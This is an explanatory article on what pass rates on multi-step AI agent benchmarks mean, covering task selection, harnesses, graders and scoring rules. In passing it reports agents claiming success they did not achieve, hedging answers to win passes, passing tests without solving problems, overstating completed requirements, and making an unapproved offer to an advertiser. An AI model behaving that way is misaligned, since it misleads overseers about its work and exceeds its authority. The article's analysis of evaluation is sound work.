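# What pass rates on multi-step AI agent benchmarks mean

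## How an agent benchmark produces a pass rate

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that runs in a loop with tools. For example, it might open a file or run some code, receive the result, and act again until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. Researchers and companies build benchmarks to test what agents can do, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a method for grading the result. The main figure reported is usually the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

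Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce tests and training data for AI developers, released the APEX-Agents benchmark in January 2026 to see whether agents could handle tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The best agent at the time had a pass rate of 24.0%. By November 2026 the best had 84.2%, on a version that Mercor had revised in between. How much anyone can conclude from either figure depends on how the benchmark produces it, and a single task can illustrate most of that process.

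### One task, from prompt to verdict

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives a short task as an example. The agent must reply with "the P/E ratio for KVUE", to two decimal places, using the implied share price from a DCF model and the diluted earnings per share from annual accounts. KVUE is the stock ticker for the company Kenvue. A price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio is the price of one share divided by the company's profit per share. A discounted cash flow (DCF) model is a spreadsheet that estimates a company's value from forecasts of the cash it will generate, and dividing that value by the number of shares gives the implied share price. The calculation is a single division, so nearly all the work is in finding the right two numbers.

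An agent works on each task in an environment, meaning the files, applications or simulated computer it can use. Each environment in APEX-Agents is a simulated client project, which Vidgen and colleagues call a "world". Teams of professionals acted out each project over five to ten days, with one expert playing the customer and others taking roles such as partner or associate. The emails, spreadsheets and slide decks they produced became the agent's working material. A project contains 166 files on average, and nine applications including mail, chat, spreadsheets and a tool for running code. Most of this is irrelevant to any one task. *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, notes that the environments typically contain many irrelevant files and applications. Web search is turned off to keep conditions the same across tests.

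The harness is the software between the model and the environment, and it supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory handling and limits. In the first version of APEX-Agents, every model gets the same standing instructions: it must attempt the task, it cannot ask for clarification, and it should carry exact values through its calculations. It starts with only a planning tool and some tools for finding other tools, and adds the rest as needed. When the text so far fills 70% of what the model can take in at once, the harness summarizes the older part. Vidgen and colleagues also set a limit of 250 steps and counted any longer attempt as a failure, because by then the agent was typically stuck in a loop.

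A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from prompt to final output. A good run at the Kenvue task would list the project's files, open the valuation model, read off the implied price, find the earnings figure in the accounts, divide, and submit the answer. The agent could pick the wrong earnings figure, because Kenvue (2025) reported both diluted earnings of $0.54 a share for 2024 and "adjusted" diluted earnings of $1.14, which leave out items such as impairment charges. The reference answer is 32.38, which fits the $0.54 figure and an implied price of roughly $17.49. Using the adjusted figure instead gives about 15.3, less than half the right ratio. Rounding the price to the nearest cent before dividing also changes the answer's second decimal place.

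The grader decides whether a run passed. It can be a test, a script, a person or another language model. In APEX-Agents, experts wrote a rubric for each task, a list of statements about the output that are either true or false. The rubric for the Kenvue task has one statement, that the output gives the ratio as 32.38. A language model acting as judge (Gemini 3 Flash, in the first version) marks each statement as met or not met. Vidgen and colleagues compared a sample of its marks with those of experts and found few disagreements.

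The judge receives the prompt, the final output, a log of what the agent changed in the environment, and the statement to mark. It does not see the record of the agent's steps, so a run that reached 32.38 through mistaken steps would pass.

Agents can report success when they have failed, which is a good reason to grade them by results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that ends a run by saying it has booked a flight. The booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. For 422 of the 480 tasks in the first version of APEX-Agents, the required result is itself a message, as in the Kenvue case. In the other 58, the agent has to create or edit a spreadsheet, document or presentation, which the judge then grades.

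### From runs to a rate

Version 1.0 of APEX-Agents has 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, in 33 projects. The rubrics have between one and ten criteria, with a mean of 4.06. The experts who wrote the tasks estimated that a professional would need an average of 1.82 hours per task. Vidgen and colleagues tested eight models in the same harness and ran each one eight times on every task, for a total of 30,720 runs. The repetition is necessary because a language model's output varies, so an agent may find the right earnings figure on one attempt and the wrong one on the next.

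A run passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. The experts were told to include only what a complete answer must contain, so an output that misses one criterion counts as incomplete. Under this rule, Gemini 3 Flash, the leading model in January, passed only 24.0% of the time, though it met 39.5% of a task's criteria on average.

That second number is pass@1, which Vidgen and colleagues define as the probability that an agent passes if one picks a task uniformly at random from the benchmark and runs the agent once. To estimate it, they first compute a pass rate for each task (the number of passing runs divided by eight) and then take the plain average of those rates over all the tasks. If c₁ is the number of passing runs on the first task, c₂ the number on the second, and so on, then

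pass@1 = (c₁/8 + c₂/8 + … + c₄₈₀/8) / 480.

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, and an agent attempts each one eight times. It passes all eight runs of the first task, three of the second and one of the third. Its per-task rates are 100%, 37.5% and 12.5%, which average 50%. An agent that passed four of the eight runs on every task would also score 50%. Someone who needed only the first task done could rely on the first agent, but the second would fail about half the time. Benchmark builders therefore often add two measures, pass@k (the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in k runs) and pass^k (the share it passes in all k).

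The plain average also gives every task the same weight, so the Kenvue question, which has one criterion, counts as much as a legal analysis with ten. Of the 480 tasks, 92 have only one criterion.

### Three scores from one year

Gemini 3 Flash had the best result of January 2026 at 24.0%, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On September 8, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page with 84.2%.

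The January score comes from a different test, so the three scores don't form a single trend. Mercor revised the benchmark mainly because agents had begun to gain passes by offering several answers at once. The new version has 240 tasks in 31 projects, according to Mercor's dataset description, *APEX-Agents 1.1*. Experts audited the tasks three times and added information to the project files wherever a question had been ambiguous. The judge is a different model with stricter instructions, and the agent's instructions changed too. Bennett and colleagues write that the clearer tasks led to higher scores overall. The rise from 24.0% to 68.6% therefore reflects both better agents and a changed test, and separating the two effects would require results from the same agents on both versions.

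The rise from 68.6% to 84.2% is easier to interpret because both scores almost certainly come from version 1.1, which makes the 15.6 points a difference between agents. The November leaderboard does not state its version, but a Mercor newsletter lists Claude Fable 5.1 at its September score of 68.6% alongside Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, which is also Argon's score on the November leaderboard.

Anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic points out, so a difference in pass rates is not simply a difference between models. Even settings that seem minor can matter. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* page gives a limit of 100 turns in its instructions for running version 1.1 on a public benchmark hub, while the dataset's own description gives 250. The page warns that results with another step budget may not be comparable with the leaderboard. The testing company Artificial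 Analysis runs its own implementation. The top score on its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* page in late November was 59.1%, for Qwen4 Max, about 25 points below the top of Mercor's list. None of the leading models on one list is among the leaders on the other, so the gap could come from the models, the set-up or both. Either way, the best score on APEX-Agents depends on which implementation is meant.

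### From a score to a conclusion

When Mercor released the benchmark, Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) concluded in *Introducing APEX-Agents* that the January results showed no model was "ready to replace a professional end-to-end". That inference from a low score is fairly safe, because an agent that fails three quarters of the tasks taken from a job can hardly do the whole job, provided that most of the failures are real. A high score is much weaker evidence that an agent can do the job. A pass rate of 84.2% does not establish that Gemini 4 Carbon could replace an analyst, because the benchmark consists of single, self-contained requests, while an analyst also sits in meetings, asks the client what a request meant and notices when nobody has asked the right question.

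Specialists in educational and psychological testing generally treat validity as a property of an inference from a score, not of the test itself. A high mark in a written driving exam is good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can park. Calling APEX-Agents "valid" or "invalid" is therefore not very informative without specifying the inference. Its November score strongly supports the prediction that Gemini 4 Carbon, in Mercor's harness, would pass about 84 of 100 new runs at tasks drawn from the same 240. The claim that it can do most of a junior banker's modelling also requires the tasks to resemble the modelling junior bankers do. The claim that a bank could use the results unchecked requires still more evidence, including some idea of what the failures look like and what they would cost.

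All of these inferences assume that a pass shows the ability in question. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits that assumption into two conditions and bases a checklist on them for people who make or use agent benchmarks. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict correctly indicates whether the agent did the task.

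Either connection can break in either direction. A false pass is a run that the grader passes although the agent did not properly do the task. A false failure is a run that the grader fails although the output was acceptable. Some invented mishaps with the Kenvue question illustrate how each could come about:

| | False pass | False failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Task validity breaks** | An old memo in the project folder already states the ratio, and the agent copies it without opening the model or the accounts. | The accounts are missing from the folder. The agent correctly reports this and gets no credit. |
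| **Outcome validity breaks** | The agent answers 32.83, and the judge misreads it as 32.38. | The agent answers "32.38 times earnings", and the judge rejects it because the rubric has "32.38x". |

Agent benchmarks are more prone to these faults than multiple-choice tests. Their builders must set up a working environment, where a stray file can give the agent a shortcut or a missing file can make a task impossible. They must also grade free-form results that can be correct in many wordings. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. These flaws distorted measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

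APEX-Agents came out after that audit, but Vidgen and colleagues made some similar checks. Experts attempted 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, without having worked on them before, and found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or accompanying data in a tenth of those. The judge also passed all 480 reference answers, which makes it less likely that a rubric rules out the answer its writers intended. But that check covers only one wording of each answer, and correct answers in other words could still fail. An accurate overall pass rate also doesn't guarantee that the individual verdicts are accurate. If five runs in a hundred are false passes and another five are false failures, the pass rate is exactly right, but a firm that uses the individual results to decide which tasks to hand over will rely on ten wrong verdicts.

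## Which tasks the rate is taken over

Even with perfect grading, a pass rate applies to other work only as far as the tasks in the benchmark resemble that work.

The first results for APEX-Agents show that the choice of tasks can change which agent scores higher. Vidgen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash passed 26.7% of the time in banking, 19.3% in consulting and 25.9% in law, for an average of 24.0%. GPT-5.2 passed 27.3%, 22.7% and 18.9% of the time, for an average of 23.0%. Without the law tasks, GPT-5.2 would have led by 25.0% to 23.0%. Gaps this small could be due to chance, but a consulting firm choosing between the two agents should still look at the consulting results before the overall ranking.

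The same arithmetic applies within a single job. Suppose the job consists of several kinds of task. Kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the real work and a share bᵢ of the benchmark, and the agent passes a fraction pᵢ of tasks of that kind. The benchmark then reports the sum of all the bᵢpᵢ, while the rate for the job itself is the sum of all the wᵢpᵢ. The error is

Σ (bᵢ − wᵢ) pᵢ,

which is zero if the benchmark has the same mix as the job, or if the agent is equally good at everything. Builders know the mix of their own benchmark exactly. They usually have only a rough idea of the mix in the job. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's tasks of each kind are as hard as the job's, and builders often choose harder ones on purpose.

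### Where the tasks come from

The surest way to get a representative mix of tasks is to draw them at random from a record of everything people in a job did, but this is rarely practical. Much professional work is confidential, and a usable task needs its files, its software and a result that a grader can check. Benchmark builders therefore ask experts to write tasks or hand over old projects, and spread these across a list of jobs.

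Four other benchmarks of professional work are useful to compare with APEX-Agents. Agents' Last Exam (ALE), which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) released from the University of California, Berkeley in June, covers most kinds of work done on a computer. GDPval, from OpenAI, covers occupations that contribute heavily to GDP. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) covers only the work of junior investment bankers.

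| Benchmark | Work covered | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Three professions, 160 tasks each (version 1.0) | Experts wrote them around acted-out client projects |
| ALE | 55 fields, based on the US occupational taxonomy | Experts' past projects, plus commissioned tasks |
| GDPval | 44 occupations | Experts from industry |
| Remote Labor Index | Job categories on Upwork, a freelance marketplace | Freelance projects from Upwork |
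| BankerToolBench | One job | Bankers wrote requests typical of their work |

For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues first surveyed 227 professionals from Mercor's pool: 58 financial analysts, 77 consultants and 92 lawyers. Core activities took up 47% of their reported time, and learning, administration, communication, meetings and unproductive time took up the rest. Respondents also described their core activities in their own words. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 18 categories and shared the analysis with the task writers. According to the paper, the analysis "informed" the tasks, which is a looser link than drawing them in proportion to the time respondents reported.

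Even a perfect score would cover at most 47% of these people's working hours. Multiplying November's 84.2% by 47% gives about 40%, but that figure is generous because it assumes that the benchmark matches the core activities in kind, difficulty and length. It also relies on people who had signed up with Mercor and had 10.8 years of experience on average, and they may spend their days quite differently from a first-year analyst.

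The way the tasks end narrows the coverage further. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) distinguishes work that is finished once the agent delivers a result from work that stays open while other people assess, approve or add to it. APEX-Agents includes only the first kind, so it leaves out core work such as revising slides that a client has sent back with comments.

Sun and colleagues started from O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, instead of a survey. They had a language model screen its 1,016 entries for work that people can do at a computer and that leaves a checkable result. This left 117 occupations, which they grouped into 51 fields, and they added four newer fields that O*NET lacks. More than 250 experts contributed, many by uploading projects that had once taken them days or weeks. Reviewers screened the submissions, engineers turned them into runnable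 tasks, and a committee of experts checked the results. Of the 1,490 tasks in the collection, 960 came from outside submissions and 530 were commissioned.

Sun and colleagues started from a list of occupations and made sure that every field had some tasks, but they did not weight the fields by how many people work in them or what those people earn. ALE's pass rate is therefore not the share of American computer work that an agent can do.

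The need for a checkable result also changes the mix of tasks. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a task they would reject, because there is no definite way to check whether the result is right. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a script can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. Game designers are mostly paid to invent games, so the accepted task is less like their usual work than the rejected one.

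Projects from a freelance marketplace are useful because they were not invented for a test. But they are still a selective sample, because companies tend to send freelancers the work that is easiest to describe and hand over. Sun and colleagues count 14 of ALE's 55 fields as covered by the Remote Labor Index and 16 as covered by GDPval. This comparison somewhat favors ALE, because it uses ALE's own list of fields.

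### Two versions of a junior banker's work

Lau and colleagues, most of whom work at Handshake AI, argue that APEX-Agents represents investment banking poorly. They point out that only 17% of its banking tasks require the agent to produce a file and that grading typically uses fewer than three criteria. The average task would take a person 1.36 hours. They also showed APEX-Agents and GDPval to the bankers they worked with, who found the tasks oversimplified, the rubrics incomplete, and essential parts of a junior banker's job missing.

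In version 1.0, 27 of the 160 banking tasks require a file, and the average rubric has 2.93 criteria. Vidgen and colleagues attribute the short rubrics to the many banking tasks that call for a single value, such as an updated EBITDA (a measure of profit before interest, tax and certain accounting charges). To reach that value, an agent must get many intermediate values right.

This is a reasonable defence of the grading but a weaker one of the choice of tasks. A senior banker who wants an updated EBITDA will often also want the updated model, with formulas that a colleague can follow. An agent can fail at producing that model in ways that don't arise when it only has to return one number.

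Adding more file tasks of the same kind would not have changed the score much. Across all three professions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.9 points lower on tasks that required a file. If half the benchmark had required one, instead of 12%, its overall score would have fallen by about two points. BankerToolBench differs from APEX-Agents in much more than the file format. Its 100 tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21, and many require several files that must be consistent with one another. Lau and colleagues designed the mix to reflect what junior bankers do, with 37% of tasks in financial modelling, 30% in valuation and 27% in materials for clients.

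GPT-5.2 passed 27.3% of the time on the banking tasks in APEX-Agents. It met all the critical criteria, as marked by bankers, on only 1% of tasks in BankerToolBench. The choice of tasks can't explain the whole gap, because BankerToolBench also uses a different harness and far longer rubrics, with 150 criteria on average. Lau and colleagues were also arguing for BankerToolBench as their own benchmark, and bankers wrote its tasks rather than drawing them at random from a bank's records. Still, the comparison is a strong reason not to read 27.3% as the share of a junior banker's work that GPT-5.2 could do.

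### Keeping the tasks that agents fail

If a benchmark's builder selects tasks for difficulty, the score can be far from the agent's pass rate on the whole job, even when the mix of task types is right. Suppose a job consists of 900 tasks, and an older agent can do 700 of them. A newer agent can do the same 700 and 20 more, for a total of 720, or 80% of the job. Two teams can both measure the newer agent correctly and get very different scores. One team draws its benchmark at random from the 900 tasks, and the newer agent scores about 80%. The other team runs the older agent on all 900 tasks and keeps only the 200 it failed, and the newer agent scores 10%.

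On the filtered benchmark the older agent scores 0%, although it can do 78% of the job. Filtering also makes progress look faster. If the next agent can do the 700 easy tasks and 100 of the 200 hard ones, the filtered score rises from 10% to 50%, while the score on the random benchmark rises from 80% to about 89%. When scores climb steeply from a low start, part of the climb can therefore come from how the builder picked the tasks.

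Luck adds to the effect because an agent's results vary between runs. If a team keeps only the tasks that the older agent failed in one run, the set will include some that the agent usually passes. The same agent will then score above 0% when the team runs it again on that set, even though it hasn't improved.

Filtering out tasks that every agent passes makes sense because they don't help distinguish the agents and they cost money to run. One run of an ALE task costs $3–10 on average and takes from tens of minutes to hours. A filtered benchmark is useful for comparing the best agents, but its score is a bad estimate of how much of a job they can do.

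APEX-Agents involved some selection of this sort. While writing tasks, the experts could collect outputs from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and "adversarially iterate", or rework a task after seeing how the agents handled it. Vidgen and colleagues do not report how many tasks changed as a result, or how much harder they became.

The January scores weakly suggest that the task writers' access to certain models affected the results. The three models the writers could consult scored 18.3%, 18.4% and 18.4%. Only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 scored higher, and the writers could consult neither. Tasks tuned against particular agents would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary differences between models. GPT-5.2 is a successor to GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash processed about eight times as much text per task as Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4, which the writers also could not consult, scored only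 15.2%.

### The hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam

Sun and colleagues divide ALE's public tasks into three difficulty tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that current agents can partly complete. Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks, including at least one from every field. Last-Exam has 38 tasks, which the paper describes as the hardest, "on which most agents achieve a 0% pass rate".

One Last-Exam task is to simulate the injection of plastic into a mold and report the resulting pressures, times and weights. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, navigated the simulation software but estimated some of the values instead of reading them from a finished simulation. It scored 0.476 out of 1, which counts as a fail.

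What the 0% means depends on how tasks were assigned to the tier. If experts chose them before any agent had tried them, the 0% is a finding about agents. If Sun and colleagues chose tasks that agents had already failed, the 0% is a result of that selection, like the older agent's 0% in the example of the 900 tasks. Neither the paper nor its appendices give a rule for assigning tasks to tiers, but the descriptions of Near-Term and Last-Exam both refer to how agents score, which suggests that the assignment was based partly on agents' results.

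The tier shows that there were 38 professional tasks, all doable on a computer, that nearly every agent failed in mid-2026, but not how common such tasks are. The Full-Spectrum tier is a better guide to the range of work agents can do because Sun and colleagues built it for coverage. The best agent there passed 23.6% of the tasks.

The sorting affects the overall score too. The best overall result in the paper is 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. It passed 38.1% of Near-Term tasks, 22.7% of Full-Spectrum tasks and no Last-Exam tasks. Without the Last-Exam tasks, its score would have been about 31%. Sun and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.7 passed more often on the full collection than on the public tasks, because the public set contains the entire Last-Exam tier and the private pool has a larger share of easy tasks.

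This sensitivity helps to explain why ALE's headline figures disagree, since they differ by less than one task per agent. One version of the paper's abstract gives an average pass rate of 2.6% on the hardest tier. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), a write-up of a talk by two of the researchers, puts it below 1%. With 38 tasks, an average of 2.6% would mean about one pass per agent. In the paper's newer results, four of the sixteen main combinations of model and harness passed one task each and the other twelve passed none, which averages to 0.7%.

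Changes in the make-up of the test between versions probably explain only part of the drop. An earlier version had about 35 tasks in the tier and 14 combinations of model and harness. Adding three tasks that everyone failed and two agents that passed nothing would lower the 2.6% rate only to about 2.1%. Some tasks probably also changed tiers, or some verdicts changed. The best overall result with GPT-5.5 fell from 25.3% to 24.0%, while the Near-Term tier grew from 59 tasks to 67. Grok 4.3, in an unchanged harness, fell from 5.3% to 4.3%. These small declines come from changes to the test rather than to the models.

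A later revision of ALE raised the scores. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund ALE, publishes leaderboards for it. The archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, lists 147 public tasks and gives Claude Opus 5.5 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. The newer one, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, lists 122 and gives the same models in the same harnesses 43.4% and 42.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the newer leaderboard at 45.9%, far below its 84.2% on APEX-Agents.

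GPT-6 Astra's two rates work out to about 50 passes in 147 tasks before the revision and 52 in 122 after it, so its rate rose by more than eight points with almost the same number of passes. This would be expected if the revision mainly removed tasks that agents were failing. The new rate is more accurate if those tasks were broken, but it reflects an easier benchmark if they were merely hard.

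## How graders decide that a task is passed

A pass rate also depends on what the grader checks and how it combines the results. Most agent benchmarks use one or more of five kinds of grader: unit tests, checks of the environment's final state, scripts that compare files with a reference, language models that score work against a rubric, and people who compare two pieces of work.

### What each kind of grader can detect

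Coding benchmarks rely mostly on unit tests, which run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in scientific software, uses two kinds. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the agent's change. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the change and should still pass, which checks whether the agent broke working code. An attempt succeeds only if it passes all of the task's private tests, which the agent cannot read.

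Unit tests cover only the behavior that someone thought to test. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, lists other faults, such as missing documentation, that would keep working code out of a real project. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for fixing software issues from start to finish, agents often wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem, and analyzing the code itself exposed the flaws.

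When a task changes something, such as a booking or a customer record, a script can check the final state of the environment. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 company workdays and uses scripts to check business results, timing and prohibited actions. An agent solves a day only if it completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, solved 69.6% of the days.

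The prohibitions matter because an agent can reach the right final state and still do something wrong on the way. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a Mercor benchmark of workdays among simulated colleagues, describes a run in which the agent acts as a television programming director. The agent correctly rebuilt a schedule and told everyone concerned, but it also offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. A script that checked only the schedule would have passed this run.

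ALE mostly uses scripts that compare the agent's files with an expert's. According to Sun and colleagues, code alone grades 93.2% of the task types they have released. A script can require an exact match for a secret code, allow a tolerance for each figure in a financial table, or measure the distances between surfaces for a 3D shape. These scripts can check thousands of values, but they may fail a different result that an expert would consider just as good. They can also be consistently wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a script that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France, and so always accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

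A language model that grades against a rubric can accept correct answers in many wordings, but the rubric must give it good statements to check. Barres and colleagues had five models read 446 runs from CoworkerBench and decide, without the list of checks, whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five models objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed the checks. Across 30 readings of the two runs with an unapproved offer to the advertiser, the models approved of the agent's work every time.

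Sun and colleagues reject any task that can be graded only by asking a model whether the result looks right. One of their reasons is that judge models change between releases, which could change the agents' ranking without anyone noticing. When they need a model, they ask it narrow questions, such as whether a screenshot has an "orange sun-like circle" in its top-left corner, which identifies a particular game-making program. Even a good rubric covers only what is written in it, so a memo with all the required figures and one invented figure will pass if no statement in the rubric rules out invented figures.

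People who compare two pieces of work can notice faults that nobody listed in advance, such as a confusing layout. In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on the same task, without knowing which is which, and say which is better or whether they are equally good. This produces a win rate, which is not comparable with a pass rate because a model can win with unusable work if the human's is worse, or lose with adequate work if the human's is excellent. The method is also slow and expensive, and experts often disagree.

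### When one missing file means zero

Most ALE tasks combine their checks using a rule that Sun and colleagues call "gate-and-score". The grading script first checks one or more conditions, such as whether the file opens, and the task scores 0 if any fails. Otherwise, it scores the quality of the result on a scale up to 1.

In the machining task, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool that will carve a part out of a block. The gate is a check for collisions: if the tool hits something or gouges the part, the score is 0. If not, the script takes 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part and compares them with a reference shape:

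score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm)

A part with 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and 98% within 2.0 mm scores 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.854. The same part scores 0 if the tool collided with anything, which makes sense because a real collision can wreck the machine. But ALE counts a run as passed only if it gets full credit, so 0.854 also fails. Under this formula, a pass requires every sampled point to be within 0.3 mm.

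In the music-transcription task, the agent turns a recording of a piece for 27 instruments into a printable score. It must deliver a PDF of the score, a MIDI file (which stores the notes for playback) and a screenshot of the score in notation software. If any of the three is missing, the run gets a 0. Otherwise, pitch and rhythm each count for 30% of the grade, dynamics for 20%, and instruments and layout for 10% each. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file, but Sun and colleagues could not confirm the PDF or the screenshot, so the run got a 0. The grading script never compared the notes with the reference, so the 0 doesn't measure how well the agent transcribed the music.

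A client who ordered a printable score would rightly reject a delivery without one. Failing an agent for leaving out the screenshot is harder to defend. The omission is a mistake, because the instructions ask for a screenshot, but a client with a good score would hardly call the job a failure.

### All-or-nothing and partial credit

On APEX-Agents, 24.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs passed, and its runs met 39.5% of their criteria on average. Passing runs met all of their criteria, so the other 76.0% must have met about 20% on average, or (39.5 − 24.0) / 76.0. The typical failed run was therefore not close to passing, although the 92 tasks with a single criterion pull this average down, because a failed run on those scores zero.

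Failed runs come much closer to passing on some other benchmarks. Snorkel AI reports an average score of 77.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon on the revised ALE, where it passes 45.9% of tasks. The payments company Stripe tested coding agents on payment integrations. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that the agents scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

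The gap is even wider in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a benchmark from November that tests coding agents in a simulated engineering company with 26 colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments begins with a brief handoff note, and the agent has to learn from colleagues and records what to build. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, on average, six colleagues hold the essential requirements. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 7 and 8 assignments, respectively.

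| Benchmark | Agent | Average score | Pass rate | Average score of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents 1.0 | Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 24.0% | 20% |
| ALE 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 77.4% | 45.9% | 58% |
| Stripe Evals | All tested | 78.1% | 29.4% | 69% |
| SWE-CoWork | GPT-6 Astra | about 63% | 7.9% | about 60% |

The last column assumes that every passing run gets full credit.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a fairly capable agent can have a very low pass rate. If an assignment has six requirements and the agent has a 63% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets all six only about 6% of the time (0.63⁶ ≈ 0.06).

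The rule can also hide improvement. When Xuan supplied the complete requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving passed about 16 percentage points more of the fail-to-pass tests but completed no more assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 had a different problem, obtaining only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held even though it sent 93% of its first questions to the right person. This was partly because it did not follow up when someone put off answering.

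The value of partial work depends on how easily someone else can finish it. A developer who knew which requirements were missing could save a lot of time by starting from the agent's code. But in SWE-CoWork, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests, so the developer would also have to check those.

Partial scores have their own weakness, because they depend on how the benchmark's builder divides the work. Suppose an output meets an easy requirement and misses a hard one. If each requirement is one statement, the output scores 50%. If the builder splits the easy requirement into three statements, the same output scores 75%. It fails in both cases under an all-or-nothing rule.

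Agents can rank differently by pass rate than by average score. With GPT-5.5 as the model, OpenAI's Codex harness passed 38.1% of ALE's Near-Term tasks and had an average score of 64.7%. ALE-Claw, the harness that Sun and colleagues built, passed 32.8% but had a higher average score of 67.4%.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

All of these figures include whatever mistakes the grader makes. Two numbers describe how often a grader is right. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails. The pass rate a benchmark reports is then

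observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

The first part counts the correct outputs that pass, and the second counts the false passes. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Vidgen and colleagues tested the first APEX-Agents judge against 747 marks that experts made without seeing its verdicts. The experts considered the criterion met in 212 cases, and the judge rejected 4 of these, a false-negative rate of 1.9%. They considered it not met in 535 cases, and the judge accepted 7 of these, a false-positive rate of 1.3%. Per criterion, the judge's sensitivity is therefore 98.1% and its specificity 98.7%. The observed rate of 28.8% (215 of 747) is close to the true rate in this sample, 28.4% (212 of 747), because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

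The judge's errors no longer cancel out when a run has to meet every criterion, so a judge that is slightly generous on single criteria can be strict on whole runs. A fully correct output with four criteria passes only if the judge gets all four right. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.981⁴, or about 93%, so the judge fails about 7% of such outputs. False passes become rarer, because an output that misses one of four criteria passes only if the judge wrongly accepts that one and correctly accepts the other three, which happens about 1.2% of the time. An output that misses two or more almost never passes.

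The grader passes 93% of correct runs and between 0 and 1.3% of incorrect ones, so Gemini 3 Flash's observed pass rate of 24.0% corresponds to a true rate of about 25% to 26%. The correction is small because most of the model's runs were incorrect. For an agent that is usually right, the grader's failure to pass 7% of correct runs would lower the observed pass rate by several points.

Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, so it could have favored its own outputs. Vidgen and colleagues found that it wrongly accepted its own output on one of 84 sampled criteria, a rate similar to that for other agents. This result can't rule out a moderate bias, but it makes a large one unlikely.

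The 7% is uncertain because it rests on only four false negatives. The 95% interval for the false-negative rate per criterion runs from about 0.5% to 4.8%, so the judge could be failing anywhere from 2% to 18% of correct four-criterion outputs. The judge also made no errors on the 480 reference answers, which suggests a lower rate. Those answers cover about 1,950 criteria, so a false-negative rate of 1.9% would have produced about 37 errors. The judge's error rate must therefore depend on what it is marking, and it may be higher for answers that agents word in their own way.

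### An error rate that does not fit the leaderboard

The judge in version 1.1 gives no credit for hedged answers, but it also rejects more correct answers than a simpler judge does. Bennett and colleagues report false-negative rates of 8.0% for this judge and 5.3% for the simpler one on 354 rubric items that they had set aside for testing. They considered the higher rate acceptable because the version 1.1 judge catches far more of the hedging.

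They do not define the rate, but it usually means the share of correct items that the judge rejects. It is unlikely to be a share of all 354 items, because 28 errors would be 7.9% and 29 would be 8.2%. The denominator was probably smaller, which fits the usual meaning.

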